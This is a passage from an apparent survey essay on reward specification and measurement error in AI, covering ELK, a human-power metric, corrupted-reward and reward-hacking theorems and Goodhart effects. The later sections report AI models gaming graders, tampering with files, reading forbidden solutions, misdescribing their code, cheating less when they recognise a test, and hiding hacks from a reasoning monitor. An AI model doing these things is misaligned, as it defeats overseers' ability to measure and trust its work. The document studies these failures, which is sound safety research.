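Asking people to rate outcomes does not avoid this problem. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide in a distant country. People notice the genocide only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and they rank those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. If it asks them to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering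 would not have fitted a premodern person's. The AI can't rely on watching people's behaviour either, because it can't learn from their choices how much they value the happiness of strangers those choices cannot affect.

Wentworth thinks at least some concepts do correspond to something in the world. Trees, for example, form a repeating pattern, and examining one provides information about others. An alien with a very different model of the world could therefore still discover the pattern.

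### Which concepts survive translation?

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when such a translation must exist. Suppose Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob's with Λ_B. Each latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given either Λ_A or Λ_B. Alice wants to be sure that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever latent variable Bob's model uses.

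She can be sure of this if and only if she can work out Λ_A from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The condition is necessary because Bob's latent variable could be X₁ itself, which accounts for its own connection with X₂. Λ_A must then be a function of X₁, and the same argument applies to X₂. The condition is sufficient because Λ_B must contain any information present in both observations. If each observation alone determines Λ_A, then Λ_B does too.

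Temperature meets the condition because two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, and apart from that their molecules move independently. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. They also prove an approximate version, in which Λ_B leaves little uncertainty about Λ_A when the conditions nearly hold.

This is progress on the pointers problem, but natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ obey a deterministic constraint and are independent once its value is fixed. Some of the quantities that matter most for safety may not meet this condition. For example, a broken off switch may look exactly like a working one until somebody presses it, so two separate observations wouldn't each be enough to infer its state. Where a natural latent does exist, somebody still has to find the corresponding variable inside the agent.

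### Asking the agent what it knows

People could train the agent to answer questions about its model instead of translating the model. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get a model to report information it has about events that cameras do not show. Their main example is a diamond in a vault with automated defences. As *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* summarises it, a predictor takes the vault's video and a plan for operating the defences, and predicts later frames. A planner searches for plans for which the predicted video shows the diamond.

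A plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing its picture in front of the camera. To predict the video by modeling what happens in the vault, the predictor needs some internal representation of the screen, but it outputs only the video. If people could get an honest answer to "is the diamond still in the vault?", they could reward plans based on that answer.

In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, Cotra explains that the problem is limited to outcomes people can understand. The thief may use technology that nobody understands, but people must be able to understand that the diamond is gone.

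Training the system on questions that people can already answer could produce a system that reports what it believes or one that reports what a human inspector would conclude. Both would do equally well in training, but they give different answers when a thief fools the inspector.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) makes this precise with causal influence diagrams. It distinguishes a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model. A sufficiently capable and well-informed agent is honest exactly when it is truthful. An evaluator rewards whichever answer it considers most probable from what it can observe. The paper calls an agent that always gives that answer an "evaluation simulator".

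They prove two results about "robustly capable" agents, which keep earning the highest possible reward when the probabilities in their environment change:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, unless something in the training favours honest agents over other equally capable ones.

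Their example is a system that learns to judge whether code is correct. Suppose an engineer labels every training example correctly. The system may have learned either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's labels. These two behaviours differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where people would most need the system's help.

The second theorem shows that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't give the probability that training will fail. It also doesn't rule out training that uses more than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, but they don't offer a solution. Their theorems assume that people and the agent share the same variables, so they don't cover ontology change or the pointers problem.

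The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes one approach that looks inside the model. This approach takes "the diamond is still in the vault" to mean that the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, and searches for cases where the model predicts the same image for a different reason. A screen in front of the lens would be such a case. A harmless new way of guarding the diamond might be one too, so people would still have to decide which anomalies matter.

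### A reward for human power

A reward could depend on what people are able to get rather than on what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose such an objective in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The AI measures how many possible goals people could attain, without knowing or estimating their actual goals. It does this mostly from the structure of its world model: which states exist, what people can do in them, and what is likely to happen next.

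A goal g is a set of states that satisfy it. The capability of person h to attain g from state s is

C(s) = 1 if s is in g,
C(s) = 0 if s is a final state outside g,
C(s) = γ_h · E[C(s′)] otherwise,

where s′ is the next state and γ_h is a discount factor below 1. C is therefore the probability that the person attains the goal, reduced for delay. The expected value depends on the AI's policy and on a model of how the person would act if they had that goal.

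Individual power, in bits, combines these capabilities:

I_h = log₂ Σ_g C^ζ, with ζ > 1.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. For example, adding an unattainable goal should not change a person's power, and power in two unrelated parts of life should add up. The exponent ζ gives more weight to goals that people can attain reliably, and they suggest ζ = 2. A choice between two certain outcomes is then worth log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

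The next formula combines the power of everyone alive at one time:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h), with ξ > 0.

The metric P gives extra weight to people with little power. With ξ = 1 and two people who each have 1 bit of power, P = −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If one loses their bit and the other rises to 10 bits, P falls to about −0.0014. Even an unlimited gain for the second person would not make up for the first person's loss.

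Finally, the AI looks ahead from time t:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ_u γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−η·P(s_u)))^ρ], with u running from t onwards.

Here γ_r discounts the future, η increases the penalty for periods when people have little power, and ρ makes the AI avoid uncertainty. The AI is more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher L, but it doesn't always choose the best-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham recommend this "soft" maximisation because an error in the model, or an aspect of power that the metric misses, may make an action seem empowering when it isn't.

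Apart from these parameters, the designers have to supply:

- a world model, with its states, actions and transition probabilities;
- a set of possible goals for each person;
- a model of how people behave when they have each goal, including their mistakes and what they expect from others.

Each input can change what the AI does. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the AI decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. If ζ is 2, the best number is about 19 when β is 3 and about 6 when β is 2.

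### Two rooms or sixteen chairs

The metric also depends on how finely the model describes the world. Suppose a person can enter either of two rooms, and each room contains eight chairs. If the possible goals are "be in the first room" and "be in the second room", the person has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If there is a separate goal for each chair and the person can sit in any of them, they have log₂ 16 = 4 bits, even though the building and the person's abilities are the same.

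A finer description can also lower the score. Suppose an usher assigns the seats at random, so the person can choose a room but not a chair. They can then reach any given chair with probability 1/8, and their power is log₂(16 × 1/64) = −2 bits. Under the two-room description, their power is still 1 bit.

The table uses ζ = 2 and ignores the small discount for delay. The first column of results counts only the listed rooms or chairs, and the second uses an alternative specification from the paper's appendix.

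| Description | Listed goals only | Every state is a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 1 bit | 1.6 bits |
| Sixteen chairs, free choice | 4 bits | 4.1 bits |
| Sixteen chairs, random seating | −2 bits | 0.3 bits |

If a finer description added three bits to everyone's power in every state, the AI would behave as before, because its choices depend only on differences in power between states. But a real model will describe some parts of life in more detail than others. Suppose the AI can take the person either to the building with sixteen chairs or to a clinic, for which the model includes only two outcomes the person can choose between, "treated" and "untreated". The person then has 4 bits of power in the building and 1 bit in the clinic. If the AI serves only this person, looks one step ahead and has its remaining parameters set to 1, it is 2^(4−1) = 8 times as likely to choose the building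 as the clinic.

Uneven detail also affects how the AI treats different people. Someone whose options the model describes finely appears more powerful, so the formula for P gives them less weight. With ξ = 1, raising a person from 1 bit to 2 reduces the sum in that formula by ¼, while raising a person from 4 bits to 5 reduces it by only 1/32. If two people differ only in how the model describes their lives, the AI will favour the one with the cruder description.

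### How the authors respond

Heitzig and Potham recognise much of this risk. They warn that errors in training the world model, its level of detail and the choice of goals could all produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so lead to wishful thinking. They call for independent red-teaming, in which other people deliberately look for failures.

Their Appendix E gives a specification without a separate set of goals. Every state in the world model becomes a goal, which makes the metric easier to compute and prevents designers from distorting it by listing some goals in more variations than others. But the number of goals then depends on the number of states, so splitting a room into eight chairs still raises the person's score, as the table shows. The starting state also counts as a goal, so two rooms give log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

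An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), considered using single states as goals but rejected the idea for complex environments because the resulting set of goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". The appendix does not answer that objection.

Another suggestion in the 2026 paper would do more to solve the problem. The AI could form beliefs about which goals people actually have, and replace the sum over goals with an average weighted by each goal's probability. If each room has a probability of ½ and each chair 1/16, a person with a free choice scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits under both descriptions. Random seating would still reduce the score to −6 bits, even for someone who cares only about the room. The AI would also need a model of people's actual goals, a requirement Heitzig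 and Potham set out to avoid.

The metric still depends on concepts that structure alone can't define. Heitzig and Potham expect that it will be difficult to determine who counts as human in very large settings. They also note that the AI might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs made it easier for those people to attain their goals. Deceiving people could then raise the metric.

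Finally, the AI's actions change the models that produce its score. In Heitzig and Potham's overview, these actions affect people and their surroundings, and the resulting observations update both the world model and the model of human behaviour. Suppose the AI always directs visitors to the two rooms and never mentions the garden. Visitors stop trying to reach the garden, and the updated behaviour model predicts that even someone who wanted to go there would not try the gate. Unlocking the gate then adds almost nothing to the visitors' measured power, so the AI has little reason to unlock it.

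Heitzig and Potham suggest that asking the world model counterfactual questions might help when a prediction influences what it describes. For example, the AI could ask what visitors would do if it had told them about the garden. But if the AI has never told any visitor about the garden, the model has no direct evidence for its answer.

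## How much measurement error can a guarantee survive?

Every reward in the previous sections can be wrong somewhere. Several theorems state how much error a guarantee can tolerate. These theorems differ mainly in what they assume about the size and location of the errors.

The simplest result assumes that the observed reward never differs from the intended reward by more than ε in any state. An agent that settles in the state with the highest observed reward then loses at most 2ε per step, because the observed reward may overrate that state by ε and underrate the best state by ε. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, considered this assumption but rejected it because it fails in the cases that worry people. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the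 maximum observed reward, so the error can be as large as the reward scale allows.

### Corrupted rewards

The corrupt reward MDP adds a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP. In a state s with true reward r, the agent observes C_s(r). Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the shower, C_s(r) = 1 whatever r is, while in an uncorrupted state C_s(r) = r. The model covers both gaming and tampering because it doesn't specify why the observed and true rewards differ.

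Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than it would by following the best policy for the world it is in. Worst-case regret is the largest regret across all the worlds the agent might be in. They prove in their "no free lunch" theorem that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

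The proof pairs each world that has true reward R(s) with a mirror world that has true reward 1 − R(s). The mirror world's corruption function makes the reward readings the same in both, so the agent can't tell the worlds apart and behaves the same way in each. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so any behavior that raises its reward in one world lowers it by the same amount in the other.

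Suppose a robot measures a reward of 1 for being in the shower and 0 for baking cakes. Either the readings are correct, or the shower is worth 0 and cakes are worth 1. If the robot spends a fraction p of its time in the shower and the rest baking cakes, its regret per step is 1 − p in the first case and p in the second. One of these is always at least ½, and more data won't help because both cases produce the same readings.

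Designers can avoid the theorem's conclusion only if they know something about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that the readings are correct in a set of safe states, such as a laboratory, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. These assumptions don't ensure low regret for every agent. The researchers construct environments that satisfy both assumptions, with plentiful good states and no traps, in which a reward maximiser still has an average regret of 1 − 1/|S| per step, where |S| is the number of states. With 100 states, the regret is 0.99.

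An agent that treats the readings only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. It comes to prefer whichever reading best indicates a high true reward, and a corrupt state may display that reading.

### Checking one state from another

An ordinary reinforcement learner receives a reading of a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the reading is too high, the agent has nothing to check it against. With *decoupled* feedback, the agent can also receive readings about states it is not in.

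Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states, at most one of them corrupt, and rewards of 0 or 1. The agent receives the same report from both states, that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The report must be true, because a false one would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary learner would see a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second, and could not rule out that both are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

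The general theorem concerns an agent that maximises expected true reward and can travel between any two states. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent's average regret falls to zero when each state's reward is reported either by a safe state or by more than 2q states. In the second case, the correct reports outnumber the corrupt ones. If at most one state is corrupt, three reports about each state are enough.

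Some kinds of feedback meet this condition more easily than others. A supervisor in a laboratory can evaluate situations that occur elsewhere, and stories can describe almost any situation. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because each action mostly provides evidence about states the person can soon reach. In one of their examples, an agent misperceives a person's action in one state, no other state provides evidence to correct it, and the agent stays there permanently. (The next section covers experiments with decoupled feedback.)

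The majority vote works if corruption depends on where the agent is and not on what it is asking about, which is plausible for a faulty sensor. But a supervisor who mistakes glass for diamonds will make the same mistake in every room, so 300 reports could agree and all be wrong. Everitt and colleagues accept that handling such misjudgements probably requires different assumptions.

### Choosing at random among the best

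An agent that can't cross-check its readings can still optimise them less strongly, as a quantiliser does by picking at random among the best options.

In a simple example, an agent can stay in any of 100 states. Ten have a true reward of 0.9 and 89 have a true reward of 0.1, all measured correctly. The remaining state is corrupt, with a true reward of 0 but a measured reward of 1.0. An agent that maximises measured reward goes to the corrupt state and earns 0. An agent that picks at random from the ten states with the highest measured rewards chooses among the corrupt state and nine good ones, so on average it earns 9 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.81.

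| Number of top readings in the pool | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 11 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.18 |

In a small pool the corrupt state has too much weight, while a large pool lets in too many poor states.

Everitt and colleagues define the pool as every state with a reading of at least δ. They assume that good states are common: for any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states are worth δ or more. The average true reward is then at least

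δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|)),

because the sound states in the pool are worth at least δ and the corrupt ones make up at most the fraction subtracted. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives a guaranteed average of

(1 − √(q/|S|))².

If one state in 100 is corrupt, the threshold is 0.9 and the guarantee is 0.81. The example meets the assumption at 0.9, but it has too few middling states to meet it at every threshold. The guarantee is about 0.94 if one state in 1,000 is corrupt, and 0.47 if one in ten is.

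In a gridworld test with a single corrupt tile, a standard Q-learning agent averaged 0.924 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. A quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.915 in observed reward and 0.765 in true reward. Its true reward varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that picks a tile at random and stays there.

In the 100-state example, the agent also has a one in ten chance of spending the rest of its time in the corrupt state. The average is still good because no state can be worth less than 0. If the corrupt state were worth −100, the average would be (8.1 − 100)/10 = −9.19.

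The guarantee also depends on how the model divides the world into states, as the power metric did with rooms and chairs. If 20 ways of covering the lens were separate states, each with a reading of 1.0, the ten highest readings would all be corrupt. The agent must also visit every state before choosing. The theorem doesn't count losses from these visits, because it averages over unlimited time and assumes that the agent can always get out of a bad state.

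Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that comparing an agent with the best possible result doesn't distinguish a disappointing outcome from a catastrophe. They suggest two other reference points. *Baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and *orthogonal value* is the worth of a course of events unrelated to their preferences. Suppose the baseline value in the 100-state world is 0.85 and the orthogonal value, the average worth of a random state, is 0.18. The quantiliser's 0.81 is close to the best possible 0.9, but it leaves people 0.04 worse off than they would be without the agent, a loss of about 6% of the difference between the two reference points.

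### Proxies that never mislead

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is imperfect but safe to optimise however hard the agent tries. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this precisely. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its return under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

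J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*. It may treat two policies as equal when one is better, but it never prefers the worse one.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean.

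That changes if the robot can act at random. It could then toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, or clean the kitchen for certain. The proxy scores the coin toss at ½ and the kitchen at 0, while the owner values them at ½ and 1, so the proxy and the owner rank the two options in opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy for a non-constant true reward is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so the true and proxy returns are both linear functions of the same visit counts. Unless they increase in exactly the same direction, some small change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other, and an agent that can vary its action probabilities freely can make that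 change. The result also holds over the set of nearly optimal policies and over the set of nearly deterministic ones.

Finite sets of policies allow exceptions because there are gaps between the policies. A designer can make a proxy by gradually adjusting the true reward until two policies tie, and stopping before any pair changes order. Skalse and colleagues present a proof that such a proxy exists for any finite set with at least two different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay level, so two policies with different visit counts can tie only if all the policies do.

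This definition counts every reversal, however small and however unlikely the agent is to encounter it. It also counts harmless reversals, where a policy with a low proxy score happens to do a lot of good. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. To use an imperfect proxy safely, designers therefore need to restrict the policies or limit the optimisation, and to know how far the agent can go before the proxy fails.

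### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. They measure this correlation, r, across the states the policy visits and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

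In a traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes when people drove normally. The trained cars raised the average by blocking the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving while cars on the ramps stood still.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

(J(π) − J(base)) / σ ≥ (1/r) · [z − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy, and z is the gain in proxy reward divided by the proxy's standard deviation. The χ² divergence measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It is largest when the agent spends time in places the base policy rarely goes. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy, which limits how much the new policy can gain from it.

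If the base policy in the 100-state example spends equal time in every state, it earns an average true reward of 0.179, and the correlation is 0.92. The theorem guarantees the maximiser a true reward of about 0, which is what it gets. It guarantees the agent that picks from the top ten at least 0.62, and that agent actually gets 0.81. A designer could therefore tell that this agent improves on the base policy without knowing which state is corrupt.

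Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation. The bound becomes

(J(π) − J(base)) / σ ≥ r·z − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − z²).

This raises the guarantee for the top-ten agent from 0.62 to 0.72 using the same information.

Both bounds require the designer to know r, and very small errors in r can matter. Suppose the base policy visits the corrupt state only once in a million steps and otherwise behaves as before. The true correlation is about 0.99999, and the theorem correctly gives no guarantee of improvement for the maximiser. But a log of 10,000 steps would almost certainly not include the corrupt state, so the designer would measure a correlation of exactly 1. With r = 1 the penalty is zero, and the formula gives a guaranteed true reward of 1 for an agent that earns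 0.

Neither theorem covers policies that visit states the base policy never visits. Liu and colleagues note that the worst-case reward in such a state can be arbitrarily bad. They also know of no principled way to choose r, so they trained agents with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. Laidlaw and colleagues say that their bound may be too conservative to help, since in some environments it never rises above zero even though a better policy exists.

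Their experiments support penalising unfamiliar situations. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, the base policy scored −72.6, and training on the proxy alone lowered the score to −599.0. Adding a χ² penalty on the situations and actions the agent encountered raised the score to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Penalising only changes in the choice of action, as developers usually do with language models, did no better than the base policy. The agent gave slightly less insulin at each step, and these small changes together led to dangerous glucose levels.

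### Errors in the world model

A correct reward can also lead to bad behaviour if the agent mispredicts what its actions will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart to the result on unhackable proxies. If an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, some policy must be better than another under the agent's model but worse in reality, unless the model and reality rank all policies identically or every policy is equally good under one of them.

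The paper then asks how long an agent can plan before such a disagreement becomes serious. Let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities for any state and action, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designer tolerates disagreements of up to ε in total discounted reward. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, must then be no longer than

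H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1, the maximum reward for a single step, a 1% error allows a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%, so planning about ten times as far requires a model 100 times as accurate. Because δ is the largest error anywhere, a single situation that the model gets completely wrong reduces the guaranteed horizon to 2 steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

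### Rare but extreme errors

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Whether this happens depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. If the proxy equals the goal plus an error, an option with a very high proxy score may have a high true value or just a large error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three cases:

- In the *benign* case, extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, and optimisation remains useful.
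- In the *weak* case, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the highest scores, so further optimisation achieves nothing.
- In the *strong* case, the correlation becomes negative and further optimisation does harm.

Earlier analyses assumed that the error was independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. It finds that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect when extreme values of both the error and the goal are very rare. It also gives an example in which over-optimisation occurs when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common.

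Heavy-tailed errors can also defeat the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty that developers commonly use to keep a language model close to its original version. Suppose the original model produces a worthless output once in a million answers and the trained model produces it once in a thousand. The KL divergence between the two is only about 0.006. If the reward model mistakenly scores that output at a million, the average reward rises by about 1,000 even though the other answers are no better. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this kind of failure. The χ² divergence for the same change is about 1, which helps explain why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer it.

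Designers can also stop training before further optimization of the proxy lowers the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids this decline, along with regret bounds.

An error can do damage even if it never gives a bad output the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, which gradually shifts a model towards outputs that score above its current average. If the proxy gives a bad output a mediocre score that is still above this average, training can stall near that output. A theorem about the optimal policy would not rule out this problem, because the best output still has the highest score.

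### Average error and worst-case error

Developers usually test a learned reward by its average error on a set of examples. In the 100-state world, the reading is off by 1 in one state, so the average error is 0.01, but the maximiser loses everything. Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). A low enough average error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow high regret.

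The average error a guarantee can tolerate depends on how rare the rarest state is in the data. If every state makes up at least a fraction p of the data and the average error is e, the errors in any two states add up to at most e/p, so a maximiser loses no more than that. With 100 equally common states, an average error of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.1. With a million equally common states, the same limit requires an average error of one ten-millionth. If the data leave out a state, p is zero and there is no limit on the loss.

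An error that is rare in testing can become common once an agent searches for high sensor readings. Suppose one plan in a million fools the sensor. An inspector who checks 10,000 random plans has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. An agent that compares ten million random plans will find about ten that fool the sensor, and it will rank them at the top if they produce the highest readings.

A worst-case bound holds whatever the agent chooses, provided it covers every situation the agent can bring about. Test data alone can't establish such a bound, because they contain only situations that have already occurred. The designers need some other reason, such as knowledge of how the sensor works and what the agent can reach, to believe that at most q states are corrupt or that no prediction is off by more than δ. The error bound in the corrigibility theorem discussed later needs the same kind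 of support, because it helps only in situations where its error limits hold.

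## Can measurements be protected in practice?

Designers can bound the error in a measurement only if they know which parts of the measuring system the agent can reach. A coding agent can often reach most of them, because it may work on the same computer that stores its tests and computes its score.

### What current models do when they can reach the grader

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave language models the task of beating Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game but hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Editing the board file is input tampering, because the stored position no longer results from the moves played.

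METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour in engineering work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, 2025) describes a run in which o3 had to write a fast program. The grader had already computed the correct answer, so o3 found that answer in the running grader and returned it, and also interfered with the clock. o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks (about 30%) but in only 8 of 1,087 on a broader set (0.7%). A likely reason for the difference is that o3 could read the whole scoring function in the first set.

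People usually look for cheating by reading transcripts or having another model read them, and both methods miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) instead plants an opportunity to cheat. For each of 89 programming tasks, it puts the solution and tests in a folder called "admin" on the agent's computer and uses software to record any access to those files.

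With no warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accessed the files in 34.5% of tasks. A vague instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction to stay away from solution and test files reduced it to zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed them more often after the vague warning (59.8%) than with no warning (47.7%). It still read the folder in 16.3% of tasks when the researchers told it not to.

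The rates without a warning are hard to interpret because the note in the folder describes the files but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the test file, and offered to redo the work without it. The rates under a direct prohibition are clearer evidence of a problem. When GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was told not to read the folder, it reasoned that running the programs inside might still be allowed.

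Reading a solution is gaming, since it changes neither the tests nor the score. Roth and colleagues note that their recorder misses any other form of cheating, so their figures are lower bounds. The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the benchmark. When they ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks, the models cheated 78% to 100% of the time on one, which sets tasks that no honest program can pass, and at most 2% of the time on the other.

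Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview also used impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the model's system card, it cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, and on 37.5% with the discouraging prompt. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, discouraging cheating reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0% to 31.6%.

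The newest models score better still. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a December 2026 test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments by the safety firm Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test covers more than tampering with a scorer. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using.

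### Measuring the cheating rate

A cheating rate is also a measured variable, and a model that recognises the test can change it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line at the start of the prompt told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The comparison uses a single environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

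Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next best model. At first, peralice thought the automatic graders had flagged some honest runs by mistake, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the code contained different numbers from the ones the model had described. Anyone who relied on those descriptions would have recorded a lower cheating rate.

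*why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affected whether it gamed a task. A low rate of gaming under close supervision is therefore weak evidence about what such a model does when it expects a careless grader.

### A penalty that changed what Gemini wrote

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to look for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. The developers wanted to reduce the shortcuts the model took (the named quantity), but the penalty depended on what it wrote (the measured variable).

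Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common;
- the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

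If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as those features, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would still have shown a large improvement.

Google removed the reasoning from the penalty's input in a comparison run. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Its results still suggest developers should be careful about training against a monitor, because this may teach the model to avoid the signals the monitor uses without changing the behaviour the monitor is supposed to detect.

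### Moving the grader to another machine

The simplest protection is to keep the grader where the agent can't reach it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) does this for 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The agent works on one machine with some example cases. When it finishes, the system freezes the files the agent was asked to submit and runs them on a separate offline machine with fresh copies of the checking code, so any changes the agent made to the tests in its own workspace don't reach the grader.

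The researchers also looked for weaknesses before accepting a task. They told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering, and gave some of them the grader's source code.

Fourteen models made 2,912 attempts. An audit found attempted exploits in 38 of those attempts, or about 1.3%, and tampering with the grader never raised a score. Isolation didn't stop every exploit, because the separate machine that protects the checking code still has to run whatever the agent submits. In eight attempts, the submitted files contained an exploit and still scored above zero, so the researchers had to set those scores to zero after the audit.

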